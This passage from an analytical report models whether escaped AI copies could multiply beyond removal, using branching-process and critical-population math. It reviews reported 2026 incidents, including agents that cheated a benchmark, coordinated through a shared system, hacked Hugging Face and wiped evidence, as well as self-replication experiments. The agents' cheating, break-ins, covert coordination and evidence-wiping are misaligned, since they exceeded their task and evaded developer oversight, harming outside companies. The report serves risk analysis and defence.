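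As Ord points out, the same mathematics applies to an uncertain hazard rate. Some economists have disputed Weitzman's method, because averaging the future values of investments instead of their present values makes the highest rate dominate. That dispute doesn't affect the calculation for survival, because the overall probability of survival is the average of the survival probabilities under each possible hazard rate, weighted by credence.

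None of this makes the defence any stronger. If half of 1,000 civilisations face no risk and the other half face a risk of 1% a year, all 500 of the safe ones and about 183 of the others will remain after a century. A survivor that doesn't know which group it belongs to should lower its estimate of next year's risk from 0.5% to about 0.27%. As Ord puts it, "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed". Each of the 183 still faces a 1% risk, and about 317 civilisations are gone.

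The estimate can improve even while the defence gets worse. Ord shows that if the hazard rises in proportion to time, but nobody knows how steeply, then the longer survivors have lasted, the longer they should expect to keep surviving. Each further year of survival is evidence that the hazard is rising slowly, which at first glance looks just like a defence that is getting better. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially.

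Uncertainty about the annual risk can also make a long-range forecast imply a higher risk in the near term. Suppose an expert puts the chance of final failure within 1,000 years at 50%. If the annual risk is constant and known, it must be about 0.07%. If the expert instead reaches 50% by giving equal credence to annual risks of 0 and 1%, the chance of failure in the first year is 0.5%, about seven times higher.

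## Is one escaped AI enough?

Whether one escape leads to an established lineage depends on how fast rogue copies multiply and how fast defenders remove them. If copying is faster, most escapes may still fail, but with enough escapes, at least one is nearly certain to succeed. If removal is faster, every lineage eventually dies out, however many AIs escape, so the premise that each escape has some chance of success is false. But this holds only while the copies stay the same and act alone. If they change or help each other, their numbers can start to grow even when defenders are initially removing each one faster than it can copy itself.

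### Copying against removal

A branching process is a model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of successors. Such models grew out of Francis Galton's work on why family names die out, and they also describe infections, neutrons in a reactor and copies of a program.

Suppose each rogue copy makes new copies at an average rate of λ a day, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of μ a day. Both rates are constant and don't depend on how many other copies exist. Let x be the chance that a single founder's line eventually dies out.

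The founder either makes a copy first or gets removed first. Removal comes first with probability μ/(λ + μ), and then the line is over. Copying comes first with probability λ/(λ + μ), and then there are two copies, each in the same position as the founder was at the start. The line now ends only if both of their lines end, which has a chance of x². So

x = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × x²

Multiplying through by λ + μ and rearranging gives (x − 1)(λx − μ) = 0, so x is either 1 or μ/λ. If μ is at least as large as λ, x must be 1, because a probability can't be higher. If λ is larger, x is μ/λ. The chance that the line ends within a given number of steps starts at zero and rises as we allow more steps. Putting a probability no greater than μ/λ into the right-hand side of the original equation always gives another no greater than μ/λ, so this chance never exceeds μ/λ, which rules out x = 1.

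A copy lasts 1/μ days on average and makes λ copies a day, so its reproduction number, R, is λ/μ. The chance that a founder's line dies out is 1/R if R is above 1, and 100% otherwise. Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, credit this result to Kendall, who used it to find the chance that a single imported case fails to start an epidemic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rogue AI makes 1.2 copies a day and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 1.0 a day. The founder's line dies out with probability 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, so a single escape is usually not enough. But after four independent escapes, at least one line is more likely than not to survive, and after 25, the chance that they all die out is about 1%.

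The same reasoning shows when a lineage counts as established. A group of n copies dies out only if all n of their lines do, and the chance of that is 1/Rⁿ. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) treats a disease as having emerged once this chance drops below one in a million. At an R of 1.2, that takes 76 copies, which is the average size of a surviving line after about 13 days. Chance alone will almost never end a lineage of that size, although defenders might still remove it with a deliberate campaign.

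| R | Chance that one founder's line survives | Chance that at least one of 25 lines survives | Copies needed before the chance of dying out is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1.01 | 1% | 22% | 1,389 |
| 1.05 | 5% | 70% | 284 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 99% | 76 |
| 2 | 50% | almost 100% | 20 |

If defenders face 100 escapes a year and want a 90% chance of lasting a century, they can miss no more than about 1 escape in 100,000, assuming every miss is fatal. If all founders had the same R, it could be no higher than 1.00001. In practice, then, the defenders need to get R below 1 for almost every founder, because having just one founder in 50,000 with an R of 2 would be enough to bring the risk over the century to the 10% limit.

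A modest improvement in removal may be enough to bring R below 1. If the defenders in the example raise the removal rate from 1.0 to 1.25 a day, R falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and each founder's chance of success falls from 17% to zero. The average copy then lasts about 19 hours instead of 24. But a few well-hidden copies can keep the average lifetime high. If defenders remove 90% of copies within an hour on average, but the other 10% last ten days, R is still about 1.25 when each copy makes 1.2 new copies a day.

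Segerie's test is whether an AI can earn enough to pay for its own computers, which covers only the part of R that depends on copying. A profitable AI still has an R below 1 if defenders remove its copies before those copies can pay for replacements.

When R is above 1, the chance that a line dies out depends on how unevenly the copies reproduce. Breban and Schneider point out that this chance, p, is no longer 1/R if each copy leaves a Poisson-distributed number of successors, a common assumption in such models. It then solves p = exp(−R(1 − p)). At an R of 1.2, p is 0.69 instead of 0.83. The average number of successors is the same in both models, but 45% of copies leave none in the model with random removal times, compared with 30% in the Poisson model. In both models, every line dies out when R is below 1.

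### Variants that spread better

A lineage with an R below 1 can still produce many copies before it ends. The founder makes R copies on average, those copies make R², and so on. The total, 1 + R + R² + …, equals 1/(1 − R), which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Most lineages are much smaller than the average. When R is 0.9, about 53% of founders make no copies, and a minority of large lineages raises the average to 10.

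Each of those copies might change into something that spreads better. Antia, Regoes and colleagues studied this possibility in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (2003), for animal diseases that infect people but don't spread well between them. They showed that anything that raises R, even if R stays below 1, can markedly increase the probability that the disease evolves an R above 1, because longer chains of infection give it more chances to adapt.

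Breban and Schneider worked out the probability with the same first-step method as above, adding a third possible event, in which the infection turns into a new variant. Let m be the chance that a copy becomes the variant before defenders remove it, and let V be the variant's own reproduction number, which is above 1. When m is small, the chance that one escape leads to an established variant is approximately

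[1/(1 − R)] × m × (1 − 1/V)

The three factors are the average number of copies in the line, the chance that a given copy becomes the variant, and the chance that the variant's own line survives. The approximation fails when R is very close to 1, so the table uses Breban and Schneider's full equation. The table assumes that 1 copy in 1,000 becomes a variant with a reproduction number of 2.

| R of the original AI | Average copies per line | Chance that one escape establishes the variant | Escapes until this is more likely than not |
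|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.06% | about 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10% | about 690 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.48% | about 145 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.8% | about 40 |

So each escape has some chance of success even though the original AI can't sustain itself, and repeated escapes can again defeat the defence. Pushing R well below 1 still helps a great deal. Breban and Schneider found that the original pathogen's R affects the outcome more than its mutation rate or how well the new variant spreads.

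Low values of R help defenders even more if the AI needs several changes in a row. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a guide to epidemiology software, reproduces Antia and colleagues' calculation for up to four intermediate variants that spread no better than the original, and the chance of emergence falls with each one added. In the example above, requiring one intermediate variant cuts the chance per escape from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20,000 when R is 0.9, and from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500,000 when R is 0.5.

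A lineage that needs several changes may give no warning before it succeeds. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a disease that had to acquire three adaptations. Its R was 0 at first, 0.1 after the first and second adaptations, and 2 after the third. In one run, the disease entered the human population 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of those outbreaks involved more than two people. When they set R to 0.9 after the second adaptation, larger outbreaks that died out by themselves tended to come first.

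The mix of defences also affects what evolves. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, predicted that a pathogen is most likely to evolve to overcome resistance when an intermediate share of hosts is resistant. The pathogen can keep spreading among the vulnerable hosts, while the resistant ones give an advantage to any mutant that can infect them. They also predicted that the chance would drop rapidly if different hosts had different kinds of resistance, and experiments with viruses that attack bacteria confirmed both predictions. By analogy, a rogue AI might have its best chance to adapt if half the world's computers ran the same detection software and the other half ran none.

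The value of m is harder to estimate for an AI. A virus mutates because its copying is inaccurate, but computers copy files exactly, so m could be zero for an AI that never alters itself. An AI that deliberately rewrites its code or retrains its weights could have a far higher m than any virus. It could also test a change before adopting it, or make several changes at once and skip the intermediate steps that protect people from many animal diseases.

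### Dying lineages and a growing total

Even without evolution, the number of rogue AIs can grow while every one of their lineages is dying out. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has permission to copy itself for large jobs. A small fraction of the copies start spawning others outside the authorised environment. Monitoring removes these rogue copies quickly enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. But the authorised population keeps growing, so it produces new rogue founders at an increasing rate.

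Cadotte models this as a source that feeds a sink. Let A(t) be the number of authorised agents in generation t, and U(t) the number of unauthorised ones. The authorised population grows by a factor g each generation, each authorised agent produces c rogue founders on average, and each rogue agent leaves R rogue successors. Then

A(t + 1) = g × A(t)

U(t + 1) = R × U(t) + c × A(t)

If there are no rogue agents at the start, the solution is

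U(t) = c × A(0) × (g^t − R^t)/(g − R)

When g is above 1 and R is below 1, R^t approaches zero and g^t dominates, so the rogue population eventually grows at the same rate as the authorised one. Suppose a company starts with 10,000 agents and adds 5% each generation, one agent in 10,000 produces a rogue founder, and R is 0.5. The first generation produces one founder. There are about 240 rogue agents after 100 generations and about 31,000 after 200, even though the average lineage still has only two members.

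Defenders in this position could measure R correctly, find it far below 1, and still have a worsening problem. Cadotte's more general equation replaces c × A(t) with F(t), the number of new founders from any source in generation t. Adding up the rogue population over all generations gives

total = [U(0) + F(0) + F(1) + F(2) + …]/(1 − R)

The total counts an agent once for every generation in which it is present. Each founder adds an average of 1/(1 − R), the average size of its line, so the total is finite only if the supply of founders, F(t), has a finite sum over all generations. If F(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1), the rogue population falls towards zero, but its total over time is still infinite.

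The same condition decides whether a declining yearly risk allows permanent survival. If every rogue agent has the same tiny chance per generation of causing final failure, the cumulative hazard is proportional to Cadotte's total. An R below 1 keeps each escape's contribution small, but permanent safety also requires escapes to become rare fast enough.

In the example, the number of authorised agents grows by 5% each generation, so the rate at which they produce founders would have to fall by more than 4.8% each generation to outpace that growth. If the company cut that rate by 10% each generation, there would be only about 18 founders and 36 rogue agents across all future generations.

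Cadotte also proves an upper limit on the expected number of escapes by authorised agents. The limit holds if the total number of new arrivals is finite and the authorised population would shrink by at least a fixed fraction each generation without them. For instance, suppose 10,000 agents shrink in number by a tenth each generation, with no arrivals and at most a one-in-a-million chance of escape per agent per generation. The expected number of escapes over all time is then at most 0.1, so the chance of at least one escape is at most 10%. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the population would shrink without new arrivals and that arrivals are finite in total, and few AI companies plan to run fewer agents each year.

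A model by the research group EleutherAI also separates "leakage", the supply of new misbehaving AIs, from their own propagation. EleutherAI attributes nearly all the uncooperative behaviour seen in AI today to leakage. Uncooperative behaviour includes much more than escapes, but if rogue AIs follow the same pattern, reducing the supply matters more for now than lowering R.

### Lineages that help each other

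In Cadotte's source–sink model, rogue agents have no effect on each other. If they cooperate, they can grow even with no new founders. Cadotte imagines two lineages, one good at obtaining the login credentials that the other needs to copy itself, and the other good at finding computing power and storage. Each lineage multiplies by 0.75 per generation when it is alone. The presence of a partner raises that factor, by an amount that approaches another 0.75 as the partner becomes more abundant:

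growth factor = 0.75 + 0.75 × P/(1 + P)

P is the size of the partner lineage in arbitrary units, so one unit could stand for 1,000 copies. A lineage that starts at 1 unit shrinks to about 0.013 units after 15 generations on its own, but two such lineages together reach a combined size of about 128 units.

The growth factor passes 1 when P exceeds 0.5, so the same AIs, facing the same defences, are harmless in small numbers and unstoppable in large ones. Cadotte shows that if both lineages start at 0.25 units or less, they shrink by at least a tenth every generation and die out. An evaluator who tested each lineage separately would see both fail.

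Defenders can also make a rogue population grow by changing tactics at the wrong times. Cadotte gives two sets of conditions, either of which would wipe out a rogue population within two generations if it stayed in force. Suppose rogue copies live either on cloud servers or on private computers. In the first set, defenders purge the cloud while each private copy is replaced by two in the cloud, so a second purge of the cloud removes every copy. In the second set, defenders purge private computers while each cloud copy is replaced by two on private computers. If defenders alternate between the two, they always purge the place the copies have just left, and the population doubles every generation.

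Keeping each purge going for at least two generations solves the problem in this case. More generally, Cadotte suggests finding a single weighted count of the rogue population that decreases under every set of conditions. If one exists, the population shrinks regardless of the order in which conditions change.

### A critical population size

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens when copies work together to spread. Its population consists of "units", each an active AI system with the tools and computing resources to help add more units. A new unit can be a copy or a different AI that the group recruits.

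They begin with units that work alone. In each interval, every unit tries to obtain more computing resources, for example by hacking into a server, and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ units on average, and the population loses a fraction d of its units per interval. A population of size N therefore changes by N × (κq − d) per interval. Whatever its size, it grows if q is above d/κ and shrinks if q is below d/κ, as in the simple branching process.

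They then suppose that all N units collaborate on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ units for each existing member, because every member can use the route it opens. The change per interval is now N × (κp(N) − d). p(N) rises with N because a larger group can explore more routes into a target. The ratio of gains to losses, κp(N)/d, serves as R, so an AI can have an R below 1 in a small group and above 1 in a large one.

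To find how p(N) grows, Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the cost rises exponentially with depth, while each additional level of depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. If the group shares the work efficiently, its chance of failure falls as a power of its size:

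1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ units, and β measures how much the group gains from collaboration. The critical size is the value of N at which p(N) equals d/κ:

critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − d/κ)]^(1/β)

In the worked example, a group of 16 units succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses. With β at 0.035, doubling the group lowers its chance of failure by about 2.4%. That is still enough to create a critical size of about 463 units. A developer who tested groups of up to 16 would see them all decline and could wrongly conclude that the model can't sustain a rogue population.

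The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the model did. Putting these into the worked example gives critical sizes from about 1,800 down to about 90. Each fit rests on only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test did not involve adding new agents. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than in any published test of group hacking.

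Several of the model's assumptions favour the rogue AIs, including that computing resources never run out and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. The results also change if collaboration becomes less efficient as the group grows. If useful work levels off because the agents share a communication channel with limited capacity, the critical size in the example rises to about 550, and no critical size exists if β is below about 0.026. If coordination problems eventually make extra agents a hindrance, the population grows only when it is between about 760 and 2,610 units, and shrinks outside that range.

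The equation also tracks only averages, which can mislead when the whole group succeeds or fails together. Suppose that a success doubles the population (κ is 1) and that a fifth of the members disappear every interval (d is 0.2), which fits the worked example. At the critical size, the group grows by 80% in about one interval out of five and shrinks by 20% in the other four. The average size stays constant, but five typical intervals multiply the group's actual size by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74. With these numbers, a typical group would have to reach roughly 7,800 units before it tended to grow, though a lucky series of successes could carry a much smaller group over the threshold.

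If rogue AIs depend on collaboration in this way, a single escaped copy is not enough, because it would have to multiply several hundredfold while conditions favoured its extinction. A population threshold would also weaken Segerie's claim that a rogue AI only needs to persist in one place to spread again. Once defenders had reduced the population below the threshold, they could expect the rest to dwindle without having to find every copy, unless some lay dormant until others joined them.

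But if a developer runs thousands of cooperating agents on the same system, one security failure might release a group that is already above the critical size. The critical size would also be smaller for more capable models, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers estimate it again for each new generation, gradually increase the number of agents they deploy, and keep that number below the critical size.

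Separate escapes could add up to a critical population too. In the worked example, with κ at 1 and d at 0.2, an isolated group that starts below 463 units declines on average. But if five newly escaped units join the group in every interval, it grows past that threshold in the averaged equation even when it starts from zero, because its net losses below the threshold never exceed 4.9 units per interval. If the newcomers could find the group and cooperated with it, escapes that would each have failed alone could together produce an established population. The defenders' chance of stopping one escape would then depend on how many earlier ones were still running.

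## What have real escapes and replication tests shown so far?

AI agents have repeatedly escaped the environments their developers built to contain them, and models have copied themselves between machines in laboratory tests. But none of the incidents in this section appears to have left an AI running independently on outside computers. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the early steps of the argument than for the later ones.

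### Break-ins, breakouts and escapes

News reports use "escape" and "going rogue" for several kinds of event that pose very different dangers. In a *break-in*, an AI gets into a computer system without permission. In a *breakout*, it gets past the limits of its test environment, for example by finding a way onto the internet. Either event counts as an escape only if the AI itself starts running on outside computers.

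An agent can break into a distant server and run commands there while the model choosing those commands still runs on its developer's systems. If the developer turns the model off, the agent stops everywhere. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, said an escaped AI might arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware without the people paying for it knowing it was there. "They can't unplug you," he told Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*.

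An "open-weight" model can become rogue without breaking out, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Someone only has to start a copy and lose control of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI researchers started launching tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it got in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

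ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to crack through the permitted flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on the evening of 8 July, one of them started leaving messages in a shared system for installing software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

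The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

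One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, the agents could run their own code on the company's servers, and began spreading through its systems. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

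Accounts differ on how long the incident lasted. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the attack at roughly two and a half days. Politico, quoted in the forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, reported that the models spent more than four days loose on the internet. The longer figure may be measured from 9 July, when the agents gained control of an outside machine with full internet access. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

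By the definitions above, this was a breakout followed by several break-ins. The agents could act on other companies' machines, but the models were still running at OpenAI, and most of the attack ended when the agents' runs ended.

The incident also shows how easily such behaviour can recur. In June, agents had been leaving each other messages in the same software system, and one had gained administrator access to it. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July, which erased the messages, and approved new experiments the next day. Within about a day, new agents were communicating through the system again. They had never seen the old messages, but they ran on the same models and were under the same pressures.

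The incident also offers some support for the idea that groups of AIs can do things a single AI can't. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. This is the opposite of self-preservation, but a lineage of near-identical copies can survive losing some of them. But the group never achieved its main goal of fooling the scorer, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The incident also doesn't give a value for β, the gain from collaboration that determines the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

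The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the list of questions and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to all of this, and one argued that the investigation should not be called independent. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, since the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them, but their account of motives is less certain.

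### Rogue AI or bad security?

Several experts think "rogue AI" is the wrong description. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, called the attack a case of negligence. Newport argued in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that giving such agents powerful hacking tools and letting them run unmonitored for days is "spectacularly negligent". California's lawyers make a similar argument against OpenAI, dismissing talk of rogue systems as science fiction and calling the attack entirely foreseeable.

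The sceptics are probably right about the cause. The agents were pursuing a score people had set as their goal, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. However, a lineage that kept copying itself to finish a benchmark would be just as hard to remove as one that wanted to survive, so the argument about policing does not depend on an AI having its own agenda.

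If breakouts come from weak test environments, companies can reduce them with ordinary security work, and the premise that escapes must keep happening looks weaker. But companies would have to avoid serious carelessness for as long as they tested dangerous models, and OpenAI is not the only organisation to have had trouble. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out hacks (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in its own tests, using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted against real people and organisations. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes attempts to trick people into adding malware to a public software project, and Fortune (2026) reports that agents also created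 fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done.

### More than 80 losses of control

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently told the state that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This is the only public figure that looks like a count of escapes. OpenAI responded by pointing to safeguards it had strengthened and reports it had published, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026).

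It is not clear what the 80 events were. The complaint calls them losses of control, Bot Mutiny calls them cyber incidents, and Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, writes that agents "escaped containment". Any of these could happen without an agent's weights leaving OpenAI, so the figure is mainly evidence about breakouts, and the number of true escapes could be zero. The figure is close to the 100 escapes a year in this report's invented examples, but only by coincidence, and it doesn't support them.

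The passage that gives the figure also doesn't include the dates of the events. OpenAI was losing control about 160 times a year if all 80 happened within six months, but only 40 times a year if they were spread over two years.

The count could also be too low or too high for use in the survival formula. It could be too low because OpenAI can report only the incidents it noticed, and the complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs for weeks before the July attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The count excludes incidents at other companies, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens across all the major AI companies. The count could be too high because incidents that share a single flaw amount to little more than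 one trial of the defences. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one loss of control or as 700, depending on the unit chosen.

Even if all 80 were independent escapes and none led to an established lineage, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next escape leads to one at 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. Defenders facing 100 escapes a year would need to keep that chance to about 1 in 100,000 to meet the 90% target for a century. Eighty harmless escapes are too few to show whether defenders meet that standard.

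Larger counts of AI incidents don't measure escape or replication specifically. A Centre for Long-Term Resilience report, summarised in oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, found 698 scheming-related incidents among more than 180,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Most were reports of AI systems deceiving users or going beyond their instructions. The number of incidents rose almost fivefold over the six months, but people post more such reports when more people use AI agents. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "it isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026).

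### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have separately used controlled experiments to study whether a model could sustain itself after an escape. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises three early experiments from 2025 that tested parts of the process. In one, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of trials. In another, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure.

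The third, Black and colleagues' RepliBench, split replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. On 15 of the 20 types of task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The success rate on each attempt can still be low, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Ten attempts is a reasonable allowance for a lineage, because it has many copies that can try. But RepliBench scored each task separately, and a rogue AI would need to complete the whole sequence.

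Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published the first test they know of that combines breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. They told an agent on one machine to break into another and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions the copy needed to act as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Each target had a single, fairly simple weakness and no other defences. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

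| Model | Release date | Weights it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
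| Qwen3.5-122B | – | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | – | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, and some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate is only 7% when those runs are counted. Refusals would protect people from a model that had to decide for itself to replicate, but they are a weaker obstacle to someone who wants to release a self-copying AI and can keep trying.

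Breaking in was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but most of those runs failed later, often because the second agent it started to do the copying couldn't find the model's files.

A lineage also needs its copies to make copies. Air and colleagues used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B as the starting point for attacks on new targets. The attacks succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, a chain of three would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

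These success rates alone don't determine the reproduction number, R, which also depends on how many attempts a copy can make before defenders remove it. If a third of attempts succeed, R goes above 1 once the average copy gets more than three attempts. At a 6% success rate, the average copy needs 17 attempts to pass that threshold. In the experiment, nobody tried to remove the copies, and the researchers prepared each target and directed the agent to it. A copy on the real internet would have to find its own targets, most of which would be better defended or lack the hardware to run it.

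One of the sceptics' better objections concerns hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay in September that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely soon. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that models could replicate on other systems, but Palisade had already demonstrated this in May. He also said that today's most capable models need massive data centres, and that few places in the world could host them. That is still true of the strongest models, but Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-centre graphics chip. The models that can hide in many places may therefore be weaker than those that can run in only a few, which would help defenders. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly small models improve, and Qwen3.6-27B already matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests.

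Palisade's results no longer show what the best models can do. By the summer, developers and the AI Security Institute were testing newer ones, including those behind the incidents described above. In an experiment listed by the *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that follows such research, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by itself. It broke into machines on a closed network of 33 and ran its AI model on the ones with suitable chips. A worm like this doesn't need every infected machine to be able to run a model, which partly answers the objection about hardware.

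AI companies now have less reason to measure replication before they release a model. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic originally treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

### Which numbers are still missing

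The supply of escapes is the only quantity in the argument with any real-world data, and those data are about breakouts. Estimating the supply from them would require knowing what fraction of breakouts become escapes and how many people deliberately or carelessly release open-weight models.

The only figures for the copying rate, λ, come from laboratory tests. Palisade's fastest chain took about 54 minutes per copy, but easy targets were already in place.

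The removal rate, μ, has not been measured even in the laboratory, because none of these experiments included defenders. The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how slow a response can be. In two and a half days, Palisade's chain could have made about 67 further steps if each had succeeded at the same speed. But OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Removing an escaped AI could take much longer, or less time if its activity were more conspicuous.

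There are no data on whether a rogue lineage could establish itself in the wild. None of the tests measured whether a lineage could pay for its own computers, replace lost copies, or adapt to people hunting it. Estimates of both q, the chance that defenders miss an escape, and s, the share of misses that end in final failure, therefore rest on judgement.

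## Could a rogue population be removed, or lived with, once it is established?

Establishment may not be final, although the argument assumes it is. An established lineage is beyond routine removal, but an exceptional effort might still get rid of it. Even a population that nobody can get rid of might do little lasting harm. In either case, the yearly risk of final failure would be lower than the rate at which rogue populations establish themselves.

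### A model with a way back

Suppose the world is always in one of three states: no rogue population, an established rogue population, or final failure. Final failure is absorbing, meaning the world can never leave it, like global war in Hellman's diagram. But defenders may remove an established population and return the world to the first state.

An outbreak here means the establishment of a new rogue population. If outbreaks are short compared with the gaps between them, the hazard rate is roughly the number of outbreaks per year multiplied by u, the chance that an outbreak ends in final failure instead of removal. With 0.2 outbreaks a year and a u of 2%, the hazard is 0.4% a year, and the chance of surviving a century is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. Defenders would face about 20 outbreaks in that time, so if every outbreak were final, their chance of survival would be exp(−20), or about 1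 in 500 million.

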